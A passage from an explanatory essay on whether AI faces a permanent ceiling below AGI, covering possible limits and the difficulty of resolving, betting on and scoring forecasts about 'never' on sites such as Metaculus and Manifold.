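| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict some chaotic systems | Yes | No, since people face it too |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star | Yes, with the same resources | No, since a brain needs only 20 watts |
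| One kind of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | No | Unknown |
| One kind of algorithm | The best possible neural network | No | Unknown |
| Training data | Few data exist on skills that people can't put into words | No, only to AI that needs those data | Yes, if AGI requires those skills |
| One starting point | The first self-improving AI may be unable to get far | No | Yes |

No row meets both conditions. The ceilings that apply to every AI are too high, and those that might be low enough apply only to some AIs.

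A limit on current methods could still be serious. Much of the recent progress comes from training AI on tasks where software can check the answers. Ord suggests that performance may plateau on tasks that software can't check, even with unlimited computing power.

Some limits affect only the speed of progress. Ord notes that it takes decades to develop a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology and months to design a better way of pre-training a model. AI may be unable to shorten some of these cycles below a minimum length. If each cycle then takes the same time and adds the same amount, capability rises linearly and eventually passes any finite threshold.

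### The brain as proof

The brain is also the usual reply to the claim that physics forbids AGI altogether. It is a generally intelligent physical object, so no law of nature prevents matter from being generally intelligent. People who still believe in a physical barrier have to name a relevant difference between the brain and everything people could build.

Penrose suggests that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine. Van Rooij and colleagues don't rely on a difference between brains and computers, because they accept that AGI is possible in principle and argue only that it is infeasible to build.

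How much the brain proves depends on where the AGI threshold is. The brain shows that a system can match a well-educated adult. But OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no single person does. Showing that a system could meet that threshold takes a further argument, for example that many copies of a human-level system could do so together after training for different jobs.

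The brain also doesn't show that anyone will find a way to build its equal. Mathematicians have known for more than a century that chess has a perfect strategy, because either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw, but nobody has found it. Similarly, if thinking is computation, some program of finite length is an AGI, and people could in principle try every program in turn. But there are about 10^301 different 1,000-bit programs, and an AGI would probably need to be far longer.

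Evolution produced general intelligence without a plan, which suggests the search for it isn't hopeless. But it took more than 500 million years from the first nervous systems and involved enormous numbers of animals. It may also have depended on extraordinary luck. Even if general intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how it evolved would come from a planet where it had. Unlike evolution, AI researchers can plan their work and study the brain, but nobody knows how much time and money this will save.

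### What a proof would change

The forecaster in the previous section started with a 20 per cent chance that AI cannot reach AGI and, if it can, a 10 per cent chance that development stops permanently before it does.

| What the forecaster learns | Probability of a ceiling |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 28% |
| AGI is impossible | 100% |
| AGI is possible | 10% |
| AGI is possible, and a worldwide ban raises the chance of a permanent stop to 50% | 50% |

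A proof that AGI is possible would therefore leave the outcome open. The remaining 10 per cent would also have to cover the chance that a workable method exists but nobody finds it, which could justify a higher figure.

A sound proof that AGI is impossible would settle the question, but people wouldn't immediately be sure that it was sound. Van Rooij and colleagues published their theorem in a scientific journal in September 2024, and Guerzhoy's reply followed in November. If the forecaster were 90 per cent sure of a new proof, and kept the old estimate for the case where it was unsound, the probability of a ceiling would be 93 per cent. Further checking could raise that probability, and the arrival of AGI would show that the proof contained a mistake or a false assumption.

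Even a proof that AI has a limit wouldn't show whether progress had halted, because AI might have centuries of improvement left below that limit.

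## How can a forecasting question about "never" be resolved and scored?

Without a sound proof that AGI is impossible, people can only estimate the probability that AI stays below it. Forecasting websites collect probabilities from many people and later compare them with what happened. Before a site can score forecasts or pay bets, someone has to resolve the question, which means declaring its answer. Nobody could ever resolve "Will AI stay below AGI forever?" with a yes, so the websites substitute something else for "never", and their percentages are about the substitute.

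### What the websites ask instead

The simplest approach is to replace "never" with a deadline. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), closes on 30 December 2049 and resolves on 1 January 2050. In July 2025 its 230 forecasters gave an 11.8 per cent chance to AI-Fizzle, the world in which AI disappoints. If the question resolves as AI-Fizzle and AGI arrives in 2051, forecasts of AI-Fizzle will still count as correct.

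Another substitute is to have a judge decide the answer. On Manifold, where people bet play money, a market on the same five worlds runs until 2150, when the site's moderators are supposed to resolve it. Its creator thought 2050 might be too early for a correct answer. The later date helps, but nobody knows who the moderators will be then, or whether there will be any. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* also runs until 2150. Its creator plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to the answer, unless they look mistaken or manipulated, and calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". A judge also has to be free to answer honestly. One commenter joked that an AI dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia, the world of benevolent AI.

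Even recent events can be hard to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how the two largest real-money exchanges settle disputes. A staff member decides at Kalshi, while Polymarket relies on a vote by the owners of a cryptocurrency, in which the losing side forfeits part of its holdings to the winners. People bet more than $100 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the voters changed sides several times even though everyone could see the jacket. In another case, the rules named a research institute's map as the authority on whether Russia had captured a town. Hours before the market closed, the map changed to show a capture that hadn't happened, and Polymarket paid out on it. Such failures are rare among some six thousand markets a month, but a market on AGI would also depend on a test that somebody controls.

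A third method is to void the market. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* asks whether AGI will lead to an agreed plan for improving AI safely. If no AGI meets Metaculus' criteria by 2050, the market resolves as "N/A" and people get their stakes back. This suits a question about what happens after AGI, but someone who is sure that AGI will never come can't win or lose anything, so the price of 35 per cent contains no information about a ceiling.

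Questions that ask for a date can leave the range open at the top. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters spread their probability over the years up to 2199 and put the rest after that. In August 2025 they put 1.4 per cent after 2199, which covers both AGI after that year and no AGI ever. Six months earlier the figure was 1.7 per cent, while Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which uses an easier test, had 2.0 per cent after the same date. The figure for the easier test should be no higher, because a system that passes the harder test could presumably pass the easier one too. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that few forecasters think hard about the probability they leave after 2199.

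A market that reports an average date has a different problem, because "never" has no date to average. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question that ends in 2100, has shown an expected year of 2036. If the market counted "never" as 2100, raising the probability of a ceiling from zero to 10 per cent would make that expected year only about six years later.

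A survey can offer "never" as an answer because nobody has to score it. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 experts by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI, and gave them a box for "never". Two ticked it for 10 per cent, 7 for 50 per cent and 28 for 90 per cent. Ticking the box for 90 per cent means only that the chance never gets that high, so an expert who thought human-level AI 85 per cent likely to arrive eventually should have ticked it. The 28 ticks therefore don't show that 28 experts expected a ceiling. Müller and Bostrom also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, as the AI Impacts project did in later surveys of researchers. The answers to all these surveys therefore leave out wars, bans and most other ways people might stop trying.

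If these devices were all applied to the plain question of whether and when AGI will arrive, the correct answers would be:

| Device | AGI arrives in 2080 | AGI arrives in 2210 | AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in 2050 | No | No | No |
| Judge in 2150 | Yes | No | No |
| Void after 2050 | Stakes returned | Stakes returned | Stakes returned |
| Open range ending in 2199 | 2080 | After 2199 | After 2199 |
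| "Never" box | 2080 | 2210 | Never |

Only the box separates the last two columns, and nobody can ever mark a "never" as correct.

### The other 20 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, regularly surveys a group of AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was also 80 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The other 20 per cent includes the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100, so it is not the probability of "never".

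The 20 per cent chance that the panel hasn't agreed by 2100 could include some chance of AGI after 2100. The experts also said when they expected the panel to agree if it does so before 2100, giving a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 per cent chance that it agrees before 2100 gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. (This is rough, since the medians may come from different people.) The chance that the panel still hasn't agreed then falls from 40 per cent in 2065 to 20 per cent in 2100. If it kept halving every 35 years, it would be 10 per cent in 2135 and 5 per cent in 2170, and the probability of "never" would be zero. But the same answers would fit a 20 per cent probability of "never" and no chance of AGI after 2100.

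The definition is strict too. The AI must be on sale, and it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that met the performance standard at six times the cost wouldn't count, nor would one that a government kept for itself. Either would disprove a permanent limit below AGI under many other definitions of AGI.

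The question can be resolved only if the panel still exists and its members agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel as a three-year project, so someone would have to keep recruiting experts for the rest of the century. Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misread, and the institute had to revise that earlier report after a critic found an error in how it had treated one.

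Estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critical forum post, reports that a 2023 survey by the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. They gave a median of 5 per cent when asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, a figure 750,000 times smaller, when asked for a "1 in X" chance. If estimates of "never" are anywhere near as sensitive to format, that may explain part of the gap between Metaculus' 1.4 per cent and the panel's 20 per cent.

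### Why betting on "never" doesn't pay

Bettors have less financial reason to think carefully about a question the longer they have to wait to be paid. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar guaranteed in 2150, 124 years from now, is worth about a quarter of a cent today. Suppose a share pays $1 in 2150 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Someone who is certain of a ceiling should pay at most a quarter of a cent for it, and someone who thinks a ceiling is 50 per cent likely should pay half of that. If the share costs 10 cents, both would do better to leave their money in a bank, even though both think a ceiling is far more likely than 10 per cent.

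The opposite bet has a similar problem. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in ten years should pay at most 61 cents for a share that pays $1 on its arrival. The two shares together cost $1, so this person buys only if the price of "no AGI" is above 39 cents. Between a quarter of a cent and 39 cents, neither person wants to trade, however sure they are, so a price of 2 or 35 cents could stand for years without anyone having a reason to correct it.

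The long Manifold markets look much like this. In *Which AI future will we get?*, AI-Fizzle stood at 20 per cent after 51 people had traded, at 0.7 per cent after 55 and at 6 per cent after 69. Traders have priced extinction at 30 per cent in this market and at 7 per cent in Manifold's other market about the five worlds, though perhaps not on the same day. Normally someone would buy the cheaper share, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference, but a commenter who pointed out that the markets were duplicates called this "arbitrage in 120 years".

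Bettors can sell their shares before a question resolves. When someone on Manifold asked why anyone would buy a share in a question that resolves in 2150, another user replied that a buyer might expect the perceived probability to rise. But such a bet depends on what other people will think of AI in a few years, and they may have bad reasons for their views.

An exchange could solve the interest problem by investing the stakes and paying the returns to the winners. Bettors would still have to trust the exchange to survive. An exchange with a 1 per cent chance of closing each year has a 29 per cent chance of lasting until 2150. Commercial exchanges also have little reason to try this. Astral Codex Ten lists "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" among the important questions they neglect, and notes that sport makes up 81 per cent of Kalshi's monthly volume.

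Winning the bet may also be worth little. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to reward honest forecasts that nobody can check, gives the example of a manager who asks employees whether the firm will go bankrupt. They can't expect a bankrupt firm to pay them a bonus for being right, so they have an incentive to say no. Someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone, or make everyone so rich that money hardly matters, also gains little by betting on it. This raises the price of "never", while discounting lowers it.

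People who bet on a ceiling can lose at any time, but they can't win until the question's last day. This also distorts scores on sites that don't use money. Suppose a site asks 100 questions like "Will this happen by 2100?" One forecaster answers 20 per cent to each, and another answers 90 per cent. Twenty of the events happen, half of them by 2050. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better.

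| Date | Questions resolved | Score of the forecaster who said 20% | Score of the forecaster who said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 yes | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 2100 | 20 yes, 80 no | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The worse forecaster has a nearly perfect record for decades, because the forecasting site has scored only the events that happened. A site can avoid this by scoring no questions until the deadline, but then nobody gets a score until 2100.

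### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some economists and computer scientists have tried to avoid the wait by paying forecasters for matching other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters with good records form separate teams and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and judge well, your best guess at its answer is your own best estimate of the truth. Forecasters could then collect their payment for a question about 2150 within weeks.

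The danger is that forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, only agreement on 500 million is stable. Questions about "never" might attract the same easy agreement, since 0 and 1 per cent are obvious answers to give without thinking.

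In June 2021 the team tested the method on questions that did have answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Some could win $100 for accuracy, others could win it for being close to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for accuracy rewards, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group, with the first two too close to tell apart. People rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those under reciprocal scoring on a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave rather than just the midpoint (−0.61 to −0.51, p = 0.03).

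This is encouraging for forecasts of next month's oil price. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves, rather than a group like their own. Skilled forecasters may also be better at colluding. A further difficulty with "never" is that no one has a record of forecasting it well, and two teams that share a mistaken view of AI would still match each other's forecasts.

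Reciprocal scoring also penalises forecasters for using information that others lack. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model should ignore it when predicting the forecast of a team that hasn't. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that all of them miss it. Larger teams won't help with a company secret, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

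### A market that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market may end at random. The last forecast then takes the place of the answer, on the grounds that the last trader has seen the most information. If a trader moves the market's probability from q₀ to q, and the last forecast is r, the trader receives

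r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

multiplied by some sum of money. Suppose the sum is $100 and a trader raises the probability of a ceiling from 20 to 28 per cent. If the last forecast is 30 per cent, the trader gains $2.72. If it is 15 per cent, the trader loses $3.91.

A trader could cheat by misleading the next one. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a trader believes 49 per cent but reports 99 per cent. The next trader has little information, trusts the report and gives nearly the same figure. If that forecast sets the first trader's payment, lying earns much more than telling the truth. The market therefore pays the last few traders a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. By the end, later traders have added so much information that an early lie hardly affects the final forecast. To have about 100 scored traders and 20 on a flat fee, the organisers would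 give the market a 1 in 120 chance of ending after each forecast.

The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If all traders repeat the same number, they all receive nothing, which makes lazy agreement less attractive than it is under reciprocal scoring. But the proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have separate evidence, so that once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence doesn't help predict another's. People who forecast AGI mostly read the same papers and try the same models. A hundred traders might add little to what the first ten knew, and the last trader's forecast would then be a poor substitute for the true answer.

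Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step, but earlier experiments with related methods give reason for caution. In one that Lehmann describes, people earned money when their reports matched. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and they were less honest than people on a fixed wage. After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of them for practical use yet.

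### Chains of yearly markets

Forecasters can also split a long market into a chain of one-year markets. The 2027 market pays out the price of the 2028 market, which pays out the price of the 2029 market, and so on. Bettors tie up their money for only a year at a time, so at 5 per cent interest they give up about 5 per cent of a payment's value, rather than the 99.8 per cent they would give up in the long market. Astral Codex Ten suggests a two-step version for elections, in which people bet today on what another market's price will be the day before the vote.

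An election market is soon checked against the result, but a chain of markets on "never" is checked against an outcome only if AGI arrives. Suppose the true probability of a ceiling is 20 per cent and there is a 5 per cent chance that AGI arrives next year. If AGI arrives, the price should fall to 0; otherwise, the probability of a ceiling rises to 21.05 per cent, because 0.2/0.95 = 0.2105. Across both cases, a share bought at 20 cents is worth 20 cents on average a year later, so the bet is fair.

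Now suppose everyone expects the price to stay at half the true probability. The share costs 10 cents today. Next year it will be worth 0 if AGI arrives and 10.53 cents otherwise, which averages 10 cents, so this bet is also fair. A trader who knows the right price is 20 cents can't profit from this knowledge, because next year's buyers will also pay half. The price can stay wrong for as long as the chain of markets continues. Adding a final market that pays on the facts in 2150 would fix this in principle, but someone would again have to care about 2150.

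### Short questions that bear on the long one

Forecasters could instead answer questions that resolve soon, provided the answers are evidence about the distant future. In its survey this spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR's time horizon. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model.

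So a question like this can bring news within weeks, but the news may have no bearing on a ceiling. One way to choose questions is to ask how far each answer would move the long-run forecast. Take the forecaster from the earlier sections, who puts a ceiling at 28 per cent, and two questions about the next two years:

| Question | Answer | Chance of that answer | Probability of a ceiling afterwards |
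|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a breakthrough? | Yes | 90% | 26% |
| | No | 10% | 46% |
| Which of two rival companies will lead? | The first | 50% | 28% |
| | The second | 50% | 28% |

The possible later probabilities, weighted by their chances, must average today's 28 per cent, and they do for both questions. The answer to the question about breakthroughs moves the forecast by 3.6 percentage points on average, while the one about the rivalry doesn't move it and so is useless for this purpose, even though many people would find it more exciting.

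When the two years are over, a site can score the forecaster's 90 per cent but not the 46 per cent, which is still a claim about "never". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that forecasters predict one another's judgements of how informative a short-run question is. This is reciprocal scoring again, with the same weaknesses, but applied to a narrower judgement. They also say that good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find, and that the gains may be modest and limited to plans for the next one to five years.

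### A worked set of questions

"Is there a permanent limit below AGI?" can be replaced by three questions that all have answers by January 2041:

| Question | How to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Will an AI system reach an AGI Score above 95 by the end of 2040? | An independent group grades the leading systems each year, using the 2025 version of the test |
| Will there be a breakthrough between 2031 and 2040? | Each year the best new system competes with a stored copy of the best system of 2030 on 1,000 new tasks |
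| Will average effort from 2031 to 2040 be at least as high as in 2030? | Auditors divide worldwide spending on AI research by the wage of skilled workers |

The AGI Score suits the first question because it has a written definition and produces a number. The organisers have to pay for the grading in advance, since otherwise the newest models may have no official score. They should also ask the question with thresholds of 85 and 100 to show readers how much the answer depends on the definition.

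For the second question, a breakthrough could mean that a new system wins at least 60 per cent of the tasks against the old one, with a tie counting as half a win. Two equal systems would almost never differ that much by luck over 1,000 tasks. The old system must fail at least half of the tasks, so that a better system has room to win.

The third question shows whether people really tried to build AGI during a decade that passed without it. All three questions should resolve on the same day, whatever the answers are, so that forecasters who expect AGI don't get their good scores first. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2040 is worth about 51 cents today, roughly 200 times as much as one paid in 2150.

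Forecasters should give probabilities for combinations of answers, because a quiet decade means something different when effort has collapsed. Suppose the forecaster imagines 1,000 possible futures. In 200 there is a barrier below AGI, in 80 there is no barrier but people stop trying for good, and in 720 AGI arrives eventually. The forecaster might divide them like this:

| Result by the end of 2040 | Barrier | People stop for good | AGI eventually | Total | Probability of a ceiling |
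|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | 0 | 430 | 430 | 0% |
| No AGI, but a breakthrough after 2030 | 100 | 40 | 250 | 390 | 36% |
| No AGI or breakthrough, effort kept up | 60 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 89% |
| No AGI or breakthrough, effort fell | 40 | 36 | 32 | 108 | 70% |

A quiet decade makes a ceiling much more likely, whether effort kept up or fell. If effort kept up, the probability of a barrier rises from 20 to 83 per cent. If effort fell, the probability of a barrier rises only to 37 per cent, and much of the ceiling's probability comes from futures in which people never try again.

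The site would score the "Total" column, which here gives 43, 39, 7 and 11 per cent. A sceptic who put the chance of a barrier at 60 per cent but otherwise reasoned the same way would give about 22, 44, 19 and 15 per cent. If AGI arrives by 2040, the forecaster will have given that outcome twice the sceptic's probability. If the decade is quiet despite continued effort, the sceptic will have given that outcome 2.6 times the forecaster's probability. Their disagreement about "never" would therefore affect their scores within 14 years.

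The set still can't score the belief in "never" itself. Someone who is certain AGI will arrive in 2300 can give the same probabilities for 2040 as someone who is certain it never will, and both will get the same score. Even if the organisers repeated the questions every decade, the two would still tie until the 2290s.

The site also can't check how the forecaster divided each total among the first three columns, and that division determines the probability of a ceiling. If the decade is quiet and effort keeps up, the site can reward someone for giving that result 7 per cent, but the score won't show whether 64 of the 72 futures or only 20 should have had a ceiling.

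The measurements can also fail. A company might hide a system that would have passed the test, or spend its research money on making AI cheaper. A system could also pass the AGI Score in 2040 while most people, after using it, agree that it isn't AGI. The site would then have to resolve the first question as yes, even though those people would still be asking whether AGI will ever come.
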